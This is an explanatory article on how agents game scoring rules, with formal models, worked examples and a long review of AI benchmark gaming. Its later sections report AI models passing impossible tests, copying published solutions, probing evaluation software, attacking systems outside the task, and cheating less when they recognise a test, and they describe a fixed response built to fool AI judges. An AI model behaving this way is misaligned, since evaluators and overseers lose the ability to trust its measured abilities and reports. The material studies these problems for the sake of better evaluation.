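# Gaming of scoring rules, and the penalties and mixed tests meant to deter it

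## What it means to game a scoring rule

A scoring rule turns observed performance into a number that someone then acts on. Teachers grade exams, lenders rank borrowers, and AI developers compare models by the share of test questions each answers correctly. The agent is whoever gains from a higher score: a person, a firm, an AI developer or an AI model in training. The evaluator is whoever sets the rule and acts on the results. The evaluator wants to know the agent's true quality, such as how well a student understands chemistry or whether a borrower will repay, but the score only approximates it.

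An agent games a scoring rule when it takes an action that raises its score without improving true quality. It has a reason to do this because its reward depends on the score. Evaluators mainly respond by penalising gaming or by basing part of the score on hidden tests, which the agent cannot target because it does not know their content beforehand.

### Three senses of "scoring rule"

Economists use the term in roughly the broad sense above. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2025) models a sender, a receiver who wants to predict the sender's quality, and an intermediary who combines several of the sender's features into one score. The sender wants a favourable decision and can distort each feature, but only the sender knows how hard this is. Ball finds that the most accurate rule underweights some features to discourage distortion and overweights others so that the score is still correct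 on average. The receiver does better with this score than with the raw features, because a receiver who sees every feature will be tempted to use them all, and a sender who expects this will distort them more.

In forecasting, "scoring rule" has a narrower meaning, set out by Gneiting and Raftery (2005) in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. It is a rule that assigns a number to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A forecaster who gave rain a 70% chance gets one number if it rains and another if it stays dry. Most of that literature concerns "proper" rules, under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) points out that some authors treat the number as a reward to maximise and others as a loss to minimise, and that in statistics "score" also means the gradient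 of a logarithmic density.

Voting theory uses the term "scoring rule" in its own sense. Under a positional scoring rule, each voter ranks the candidates, each place on the ballot earns a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. The best-known example is the Borda count, which gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points when there are four candidates. Those with a reason to manipulate such a rule include the voters, who receive no score themselves. From here on, "scoring rule" without a qualifier has the broad sense.

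### Gaming and honest improvement

A student can raise an exam mark by mastering the material or by perfecting test-taking strategies. *Strategic Evaluation* (Laufer, Levy and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce the distinction between learning and gaming. Both methods take effort and raise the mark, but only studying the material leaves the student knowing more of it.

Scores can also be gamed in federated learning, in which several organisations, such as hospitals, train one shared AI model without pooling their data. A central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it on its own records and returns an update, and the server merges the updates and tests the result. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when rewards, rankings or access rights depend on those tests. The tests use a finite and possibly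 public set of examples. True quality is how well the model works in actual use, including for rare groups that the tests may barely cover. If the examples are public, a hospital that wants credit can tune its updates to them, which raises the score without making the model better for patients. The server has the test results but no record of what the hospital did, so it cannot detect the gaming from the score alone.

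Kim and colleagues distinguish gaming from improvement by comparing the changes in a participant's score and true quality when it alters its behaviour and everyone else carries on as before. The participant is gaming if its score rises while its quality stays level or falls, and "strongly gaming" if quality falls. Motive plays no part in this definition, so a student who learns chemistry purely for the grade has still improved. The definition is also crude in mixed cases. Someone who drills exam tricks for a month will probably learn a little chemistry along the way, and even a tiny gain in understanding means that none of the month counts as gaming.

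Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification, where the rule sorts people into groups such as approved and rejected applicants. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) recounts that in the classical models, agents could expend resources to alter their visible features, but this never changed the truth about them, so every response to the rule was gaming. Later work distinguished features that cause the outcome from those that are only correlated with it. If a higher income makes people more likely to repay, then a borrower who earns more has improved, while a borrower who changes something only correlated with repayment has gamed the rule. This test is sensible, but the evaluator must know which features are causes. The 2026 paper does not sort features into causal and non-causal ones in advance, and in its model, which changes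 count as manipulation depends on the rule in force.

Real applicants often both improve and game. Agents do the same in the models of the thesis *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), and the evaluator sees only the features they report. The thesis proves that, in the setting it analyses, a linear rule can still classify every agent correctly and also qualify everyone who is able to improve.

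A harder disagreement concerns whose aims count. Laufer and colleagues argue that evaluators are strategic too, and that what an evaluator wants to find may differ from what society wants found. In their main example, a law school offers golf lessons, and an elite firm that likes to hire people from privileged backgrounds takes familiarity with golf as a sign of one. A capable student from a modest background takes the lessons, talks easily about golf at the interview and gets the job. The student has faked the sign the firm was looking for, but from society's point of view a good lawyer has got past an unjust barrier, and Laufer and colleagues think the lessons may well be ethically acceptable. They warn that using phrases such as "gaming the system" can prejudge a case like this.

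By the definition alone, the student gamed the interview, since the lessons raised the score without changing the student's legal skill or family background. Even this is open to argument if the firm's lawyers really do win clients on the golf course. It seems best to use "gaming" to describe what happened to the score and to true quality, and to treat blame as a separate question that depends partly on whether the evaluator's aims deserve respect. Likewise, true quality means what the evaluator cares about, whether or not they should.

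### A model with one gameable direction

A gameable direction is a change in behaviour that moves the score but not true quality. Drilling exam tricks is an example, at least if it takes no time away from study. Let z be how far the agent goes in that direction, for instance in hours of drilling. Each unit of z earns the agent a reward of r through the score, a slope that combines how much a unit of gaming moves the score with how much each point is worth to the agent. Gaming also costs the agent ½kz², where k sets how quickly the cost climbs. Because z is squared, the first few minutes cost almost nothing, and each further hour costs more than the one before as the easy tricks run out.

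The agent's net gain is the reward minus the cost:

rz − ½kz²

A little more gaming brings in r per unit and costs kz per unit, which is the derivative of ½kz². The agent does well to continue as long as r is larger than kz, and to stop when the two are equal. The best shift is therefore

z = r/k

Putting this back into the net gain gives

r(r/k) − ½k(r/k)² = r²/k − r²/(2k) = r²/(2k)

With r = 2 and k = 1, the best shift is 2 and the gain is 2 (middle row of the table).

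| Shift z | Reward rz | Cost ½kz² | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

An agent who went on to 3 would get a higher score and be worse off for it.

If r doubles to 4, the best shift also doubles to 4, the reward is 16, the cost is 8, and the net gain is 8. Doubling the slope quadruples the net gain because a steeper slope increases the reward for each unit of gaming, which leads the agent to do more of it. The net gain from each additional unit falls steadily from r at the start to zero at the best shift, so it averages r/2. The agent carries out r/k units, and both figures grow in proportion to r.

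This is the one-dimensional case of a quadratic model in the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper, where the agent can game the score in many directions at once. The cost curve is chosen for convenience, and some conclusions depend on it. Because the first small amount of gaming costs almost nothing, the agent always games a little whenever r is above zero. Real agents may face a fixed cost to start, such as a bad conscience or the time it takes to find the trick, and would then game only if r²/(2k) exceeds that cost. If each unit of gaming cost the same as the last, the agent would game either not at all or as much as it could.

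The slope also depends on the stakes. If an evaluator starts to allocate money by a ranking it had published only for information, r rises even though the test is the same, and the gain from gaming rises with the square of r. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers put pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The model contains one simple mechanism for this, since the slope is near zero when nobody acts on a measure and rises when the measure becomes a target.

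### The manipulability index and the price of gaming

The manipulability index, M, is the largest net gain an agent can get from the score without improving true quality. In the model, M = r²/(2k), which equals 2 in the worked example. When M = 0, no form of gaming leaves the agent better off.

Kim and colleagues, who named the index, have defined it in two ways. In the first version of their paper, it is a net gain of this kind. In the later version, it is the rise in the score divided by the rise in true quality, for whichever change in behaviour makes that ratio largest. They add a small constant, ε, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

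Unlike the net gain, the ratio detects mixed cases in which the score rises a lot and quality improves only slightly. But for pure gaming the rise in quality is zero, so the size of the ratio depends on the arbitrary constant ε. A score gain of 4 gives an index of 400 if ε is 0.01 and 4,000 if ε is 0.001. Honest improvement also pushes the ratio above zero whenever it raises the score, so the index can reach zero only under a rule that gives nobody any way to raise their score, which an evaluator is unlikely to want. The ratio also ignores the effort that gaming takes, so it counts even tricks that nobody would find worth the trouble. From here on, M means the net gain.

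The price of gaming measures the damage to the evaluator. It is the share of attainable true quality that disappears when agents game:

(quality without gaming − quality with gaming) ÷ quality without gaming

Kim and colleagues measure the price of gaming against the best result that agents could reach under the same rules if they acted honestly. Suppose the hospitals' shared model would diagnose 80 patients in 100 correctly if every hospital trained it honestly, but diagnoses 72 correctly when they game. The price of gaming is then 8/80, or 10%. Because the benchmark changes with the rules, the figure is awkward for comparing one rule with another. A rule under which the model diagnoses only 72 patients correctly, whether or not the hospitals game, has a price of gaming of zero.

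M and the price of gaming can differ because M measures what the agent gains, while the price measures what the evaluator loses. If a student drills exam tricks in time they would otherwise have spent watching television, M may be large while the price is zero. If they would otherwise have spent that time studying, they learn less and the price is positive. Kim and colleagues link the two measures using the ratio version of the index. Under what they call mild regularity conditions, switching to a rule with a lower index raises the worst-case price of gaming by at most a slack term, which allows for agents settling into a different pattern of behaviour when the rule changes. Unless the evaluator has some idea how large the slack is, the result is a reason to expect that lowering the index will help, but not much of a guarantee.

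In the one-direction model, a penalty makes the cost curve steeper if the agent expects to lose more the further it shifts. If the penalty grows with the square of the shift, k becomes k + α, where α measures the penalty's strength. Mixing in hidden tests lowers the slope r. If hidden tests make up a share π of the score and gaming doesn't improve the agent's results on them, only the remaining 1 − π of the score responds to gaming, so r falls to (1 − π)r. M is more sensitive to r than to k because it depends on the square of r. In the worked example, a penalty that doubles k lowers M from 2 to 1, whereas hidden tests that halve r lower it to ½.

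## How agents raise a score without doing better

The shift z in the one-direction model could stand for many kinds of behaviour, but most of the gaming that researchers have measured takes one of four forms. An agent can move effort towards whatever the score measures, improve the presentation of its work but not the content, report only the best of many attempts, or satisfy the checker without doing the task.

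### Moving effort towards what the score measures

A school that pays teachers by their pupils' arithmetic results will probably improve those results, but its pupils will learn less history if the extra hours come out of history lessons. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom found in 1991 that agents with several tasks shift effort from those that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. A year later George Baker showed that paying for a measure systematically distorts behaviour when the measure imperfectly tracks what the employer wants.

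Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply these ideas to AI models. In their model, the quality of a piece of work has several dimensions, and the agent divides a fixed budget of effort among them. The evaluator cares about each dimension with a weight w. If the score covers that dimension, it has a weight r in the score. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the score drives the agent, as opposed to the evaluator's real aims. The agent then behaves as if a measured dimension had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured one had only (1 − λ)w. Dividing by w gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index:

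D = λr/w + (1 − λ) for a measured dimension

D = 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension

Suppose an evaluator wants a chatbot's answers to be accurate, pleasant to read and candid about doubt, and cares about all three equally, so w = 1 for each. The score gives accuracy a weight of 0.5, pleasantness a weight of 2 and candour a weight of 0. Let λ be ½. The chatbot has 49 units of effort to spend, and the quality it achieves on each dimension is the square root of the effort it spends there, so each further unit adds less. The evaluator would like an equal split. The chatbot shifts effort until one more unit would be worth the same to it on every dimension, which here makes the effort on each dimension proportional to the square of D.

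| Dimension | Score weight r | Index D | Ideal effort | Actual effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.5 | 0.75 | 16.3 | 9 |
| Pleasantness | 2 | 1.5 | 16.3 | 36 |
| Candour | none | 0.5 | 16.3 | 4 |

Gaming lowers true quality by about 9%, from 12.1 under the equal split to 3 + 6 + 2 = 11, but raises the score by a third, from 10.1 to 13.5. Accuracy suffers even though the score measures it, because working on pleasantness raises the score much more.

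Wang and Huang also state that the agent puts too much effort into a measured dimension if D is above 1 and too little if D is below 1. With a fixed budget this is wrong, because only the relative sizes of the indices matter. If accuracy and pleasantness each had a score weight of 0.8, both would have an index of 0.9, yet each would get about 21 units of effort, well above the ideal 16.3. Candour, with an index of 0.5, would still get too little. The index is a good guide to where effort will shift, but an evaluator has to compute it for every dimension before drawing conclusions about any one of them.

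Their main claim is that some distortion is inevitable. The proof is sound, but it requires that the agent respond at least partly to the score, that the score leave something out, and that the effort budget be fixed. With a fixed budget, more effort on one dimension leaves less for the others. If the chatbot could put in unlimited effort, and each extra unit were no harder than the last, it would still put too little into candour because it only half shares the evaluator's aims, but a higher reward for pleasantness would not reduce its effort on candour. Wang and Huang acknowledge that the loss also shrinks when effort on one dimension helps another, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

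A score leaves something out if any kind of quality fails to move it by the right amount, and this is hard to avoid whether the evaluator publishes one number or twenty. Wang and Huang argue that a grader who gives one overall mark controls very little, because the mark provides only one dimension of feedback. But the evaluator's objective in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, so a grader who could estimate that sum accurately would give the agent no reason to distort anything.

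Wang and Huang expect the problem to get worse as AI models gain tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. Each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that a model might combine. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. An evaluator who runs five checks per tool covers 91% of the list with 10 tools and 10% with 100. Coverage falls towards zero if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang think this is the normal case, because no developer's evaluation budget grows that fast for long. They do not consider an evaluator who tests a few pairs at random without the agent knowing which.

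Lower coverage also need not mean greater distortion. In the square-root example, suppose two measured dimensions each have the correct score weight of 1. With one unmeasured dimension, the price of gaming is 3.8%. With 98 unmeasured dimensions, it is 0.9%, because the score now has little influence on how the agent divides its effort. If the score instead keeps its overall influence, so that the two measured dimensions have a weight of 50 each, the price is about 73%. Something like this last case seems plausible for a model whose training rewards little besides the score. But Wang and Huang's conclusion that gaming grows without bound depends on the score keeping its influence, which they do not prove.

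They report no experiments. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest measurement. It studies Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer, with the votes determining a public ranking. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model under a fixed training budget and varied the share of the data that came from the Arena. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Other tasks benefited little. This is roughly the pattern that diverted effort should produce, although the result elsewhere was a small benefit rather than a loss. LMArena, which runs the website, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions graded by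 an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes.

Changing the measure can lead agents to game the score in a different way. In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) compare AI tools that comment on programmers' code. They point out that scoring a tool only on the share of its comments that prove useful rewards it for making few comments, while scoring it only on the share of problems it catches rewards it for commenting on everything.

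### Changing the presentation but not the content

Graders rely on cues such as fluency and confidence. A fluent, confident answer is more likely to be right than a muddled one, so a grader who rewards these cues will often reach the same verdict as someone who checks the facts. But an agent can make an answer more fluent and confident without making it more accurate. This takes an AI model very little effort, since it can rewrite an answer in seconds. In the one-direction model, k is then small, and M can be large even if the change in style earns only a modest reward.

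In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how well gaming works against automatic metrics, which score a text by comparing it with a reference text. They altered peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions from seven datasets without adding relevant information. The six alterations were rewriting the text in a different style, appending the same empty filler sentences to every text, and changing the tone in four ways, to make the claims more favourable, less favourable, more hedged or more extreme. The researchers did not use every alteration on every dataset, and ran 30 tests on each metric. A metric failed a test if the altered texts scored significantly higher on average than the originals.

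The metrics included four AI judges, which are language models that grade a text against the reference. They failed between 18 and 26 of the 30 tests, when chance alone would produce one or two failures. Yet their scores matched human ratings more closely than those of any other metric in the study. GPT-5-mini, for instance, failed 19 tests but had the highest correlation with human ratings on three of the four datasets that allowed the comparison. Both findings can hold because the correlations came from texts that nobody had altered to raise the judge's score. Metrics that estimate how much information a text shares with the reference were much harder to game.

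Some gains were modest. When Xu and colleagues had a model rewrite reviews of conference papers, the scores Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the reviews rose by a quarter of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average review to about the 60th percentile. Part of the rise may be deserved, since the rewriting could reorganise the review, and a clearer review is more useful.

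The same judges had more trouble with texts based on less information. Xu and colleagues had an AI model write news summaries from only the headline and opening paragraph, and medical answers from little more than the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the summaries 0.28 standard deviations above the originals, and the medical answers 1.18 above. Xu and colleagues treat this as a failure of the judge, which seems right for the news summaries. The medical case is harder to interpret, because the original answers were also machine-written and the newer model may have had more medical knowledge.

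An answer can score well with no relevant content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave every question the same fixed response, designed to exploit AI judges. It won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0 after an adjustment for length, and scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. These results are two years old, and anyone who read a few of the answers would have noticed the trick. But the response could be designed without seeing the benchmark's questions, so keeping them secret offers little protection against this kind of exploit.

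A model can learn to raise its score without doing better, even if no one intends it to. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a case at OpenAI. A reward model, which scores outputs during training, gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models in training learned to mention them. OpenAI then used some of their outputs to train further models, which reinforced the habit.

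Developers can also tune a model's style for human voters. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to add the publicly available version to the ranking as well (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The statement does not establish whether the customised model was any less useful.

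### Reporting only the best of many attempts

Scores usually depend partly on luck. A developer who tests many versions of a model and publishes only the top score is selecting for luck as well as quality, so the published score will tend to be too high even if every test was fair.

Suppose that all the versions are equally good, and that each score equals the true quality plus an independent random error that follows a bell curve. The chance that one score is less than x standard errors too high is Φ(x), the area under the curve to the left of x. Because the errors are independent, the chance that this holds for all N scores is Φ(x)ᴺ. For N = 27, this equals one half at x = 1.95, so the best of 27 scores has an even chance of being at least 1.95 standard errors too high. On average, it is almost exactly 2 standard errors too high.

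| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the benefit comes early. Going from 27 versions to 50 adds only a quarter of a standard error.

Singh and colleagues found that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 over the period they examined. Developers could keep the scores of unreleased versions private, and Singh and colleagues argue that only a few large companies knew how much private testing was possible. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed.

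The two sides also disagree about how much a developer gains. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to the Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objects that the confidence intervals overlap, and the gap is unremarkable. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction, which suggests a standard error of about 11 points, so two identical models will differ by 12 points on average. But an error that large also leaves room for selection, since the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points too high.

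LMArena gives a smaller figure. It simulated 50 identical submissions with 3,000 votes and found that the best score was about 11 points too high. By the table above, this implies a standard error of about 5 points, and so an excess of about 10 points for 27 versions. Luck affects a score less when there are more votes, so both estimates may be right for the number of votes they assume.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger numbers, which are harder to defend. It says in one passage that testing 10 versions raises the best simulated score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. More versions should produce a larger gain, so the two figures cannot describe the same simulation. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena objects that the size of the gain depends entirely on how much the simulated scores vary, which Singh and colleagues chose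 arbitrarily. LMArena adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

If one version really is better, publishing it is an improvement, and only the lucky part of its score comes from gaming. In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger model. They scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in how much visitors liked the answers. Whether the preferred version is also better for other purposes depends on how well Arena votes track true quality.

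LMArena further argues that the bias fades as new votes come in after release. It does, but only gradually if the old votes still count. A score that is 10 points too high after 3,000 votes will still be about 5 points too high after 3,000 more. If a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, LMArena planned to label the score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. The programmer Simon Willison thought LMArena's first public reply had missed the main issue, which was that a developer who can test dozens of versions and quietly withdraw the losers has a strong incentive to do so. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since several Cohere employees co-wrote the study and Cohere enters its own models on the Arena, while LMArena was defending its product.

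Luck matters less than the table suggests on a benchmark with fixed questions, because versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, and luck that they all share cannot help one beat the others. If the errors of each pair of versions have a correlation of 0.56, the expected excess for 27 versions falls from 2 standard errors to about 1.3 (2 × √(1 − 0.56)). Yang and Chen (2026) calculate in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that 27 correlated versions require the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the correlated versions are.

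Yang and Chen audited the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. They examined 394 cases in which a model from one provider ranked just above a model from another. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to rule out chance, even if nobody had selected the best of several versions. At most one of the other three leads remained statistically significant after a correction for 27 hidden versions. Yang and Chen do not know how many versions developers tested, so the results are evidence that the rankings are fragile, not that developers gamed them. The audit suggests that a small amount of selection can change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

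Developers can also choose which benchmark to report. According to Zhang and colleagues, every AI code-review vendor that publishes a benchmark ranks first on it.

### Satisfying the checker instead of the task

An automatic checker looks for evidence that an agent has done a task, such as a program that passes its tests or a secret code retrieved in a simulated break-in. An agent that gets this evidence without doing the task as intended receives full marks without having the skill the test was supposed to measure. When an AI model does this, researchers usually call it cheating or reward hacking.

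Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how often models cheat on tests by creating tasks that no model could pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, then told models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests. Any pass was therefore a sign of cheating. On tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing bugs in real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% when the tests contained one wrong expected result and 54% when they contained two that contradicted each other. On shorter, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

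Those rates describe what a model does when it has no honest way to succeed, and the share of false passes on ordinary tasks could be much lower. The rates also depend on how the instructions are worded. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when Zhong and colleagues switched to a strict prompt that told it to stop and report any flawed test. The strict prompt made less difference on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate was 54% with it and 66% with a looser version. Giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut its SWE-bench rate from 54% to 9%, but the same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

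In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that models also cheated often on tasks they could solve honestly. The study ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. Without those passes, the average was 26.1%. This lower figure probably understates what the models could do, since some might have solved the task if they had not found a shortcut. Even so, for some models the ordinary pass rate was up to five times the honest one.

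Kouremetis cites two earlier audits that found much less cheating, one in 0.3% of all logs and the other in 3.4% of successful runs. The three figures have different denominators, and the models may have differed too, so the figures alone do not show that cheating has increased. Kouremetis also tried listing forbidden behaviour in the prompt and warning that cheating would count as failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still produced passes by cheating, and four cheated more than before.

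*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. Models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that were not part of the task, or probed the evaluation software for the answer. AISI used another AI model to find both successful and failed attempts, and regards its counts as lower bounds because that model may miss some. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and believes that no successful cheating has inflated them.

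It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhong and colleagues found that they tended to on SWE-bench, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. AISI found no clear trend and suspects that the details of training matter more than capability. Even if stronger models cheat at the same rate as weaker ones, cheating can make their abilities very hard to measure.

In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400)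 when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement, and relied on other benchmarks and the longer-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Long tasks seem to be a particular problem. In METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks that take a person more than eight hours. These tasks matter most for measuring the strongest models, and there are few of them, so a handful of false passes can change the result.

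A model can also pass a test by recalling the solution from memory. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used version of SWE-bench, was the field's standard for 18 months. Zhang and colleagues report that it went out of use in February 2026, after leading models were found to reproduce the official solutions word for word from their training data. The checker was right to accept this code, which did fix the bugs, but a pass no longer showed whether a model could work out the solution or had already seen it.

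The newest models appear to cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A small November study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), points the same way but gives a reason for caution. It tested models in settings designed to tempt them into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, which had the next lowest rate.

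In one of those settings, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line in the prompt said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers a single setting. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, its measured cheating rate is itself a score that can improve without a matching change in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader in a separate programming task that was not designed as a trap.

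## How the way scores are combined affects rankings

Most AI benchmarks contain many tasks, so an agent that games one of them does not necessarily rise in the overall ranking. The rule for combining the task scores determines how many tasks an agent must game to reach the top.

### Common rules and a worked example

The arithmetic mean is the sum of a model's task scores divided by the number of tasks, and the median is the middle score. The mean win rate is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks, so it depends only on the order of the models on each task. The Borda count gives a model one point per task for each rival it beats. If no scores tie, it ranks models the same way as the mean win rate, since both depend only on the number of rivals beaten. Pairwise majority compares models two at a time and ranks one above the other if it scores higher on more tasks.

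Suppose three models take five tasks, each marked out of 100. Model A scores highest on every task, and model B is a close second on all but the last.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Mean | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | 74 | 71 | 65 | 58 | 70 | 100% |
| B | 78 | 70 | 69 | 63 | 20 | 60 | 40% |
| C | 61 | 52 | 48 | 49 | 40 | 50 | 10% |
| B, trained on task 5 | 78 | 70 | 69 | 63 | 100 | 76 | 60% |

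B's developer then trains it on the questions from task 5, which raises its score on that task from 20 to 100 and its mean to 76, ahead of A's. Under the mean win rate, A drops to 90% but stays well ahead of B, because B has overtaken its rivals on only one task. Raising B's task 5 score to just 59 would have improved its win rate by the same amount. A also stays first under pairwise majority, since it still beats B on four of the five tasks. If models were ranked by their median scores, B's developer would have to train it on two tasks to put it first. Under the mean win rate, the Borda count or pairwise majority, it would take three.

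Whether the mean or the win rate picks the right winner depends on how B gained its 80 points. If B memorised the answers, the mean picks the wrong winner. But if the developer fixed a real weakness, most users would probably prefer B, which would be far better than A on one task and only slightly worse on the others. The win rate resists gaming partly because it ignores the size of score differences, which an evaluator might want to know.

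### How many tasks a developer must train on

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would need to target on real leaderboards, at minimum, to put its model first or level with the leader. The developer trains the model on the test data for the chosen tasks. The paper assumes that this raises the model's scores on those tasks and leaves its other scores and all rivals' scores unchanged.

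They used the scores of 22 models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, recorded by HELM, a benchmarking project at Stanford University. They also used the scores of 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), taken from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They treated each model in turn as the one whose developer cheats, and set its score on every chosen task to 100%. The table gives the median number of tasks needed for all models and for the quarter with the highest mean scores.

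| Rule | MMLU, all models | MMLU, top quarter | BBH, all models | BBH, top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 6.5 | 13 (54%) | 9 |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 9.5 | 12 (50%) | 10 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 18 | 12 (50%) | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 21 | 22 (92%) | 18 |

If models are ranked by mean score, a developer gains most by starting with the tasks where its model has the most room to improve, and a few of these may be enough to close the gap. Under pairwise majority, a model that comes first on half the tasks at least ties with every rival, so it never needs more than half, and the typical model needs exactly half. Under the mean win rate, a model may need more than half, because to overtake a leader that beats nearly every rival on nearly every task, it has to do almost the same.

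The top quarter of models matters most, because those models are the most likely to take first place by cheating. Among them, the mean win rate is still the hardest rule to rig, but on MMLU its lead over pairwise majority is small and is based on only six models. The mean win rate is not the hardest rule to rig for every model, however. On BBH, about 22 models could come first by cheating on five tasks or fewer under the mean win rate, compared with about 15 under pairwise majority and 44 under the mean.

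Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the cheapest set of tasks is NP-hard under the Borda count and the mean win rate, so no known method can do it quickly for every benchmark. This offers little protection in practice, because their exact calculations for both benchmarks, together with the statistical tests, took no more than two hours on a laptop.

They acknowledge that their assumptions favour the developer. Training on leaked test data may raise a score only partly, and it can make a model worse at other tasks, so a real developer might need more tasks than the table suggests. Assuming perfect scores may also exaggerate how easily the mean can be gamed, because the mean counts the full size of every gain. In the worked example, a rise from 20 to 60 on task 5 would put B first on that task but leave its mean at 68, still behind A.

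A larger problem is that the number of tasks may be a poor measure of how hard a ranking is to game. Gordienko and colleagues argue that training on more tasks costs more and is easier to detect. But MMLU is public, and a developer willing to train on 16 of its subjects may find it hardly any harder to train on 45. A more robust rule for combining scores makes more difference when the tasks come from separate sources or when some of them are hidden tests.

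### What the sturdier rules cost

Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) chose the mean win rate for *HELM Lite* because their tasks used different metrics, and averaging those is hard to justify. They noted that a model's win rate depends on which other models it is compared with.

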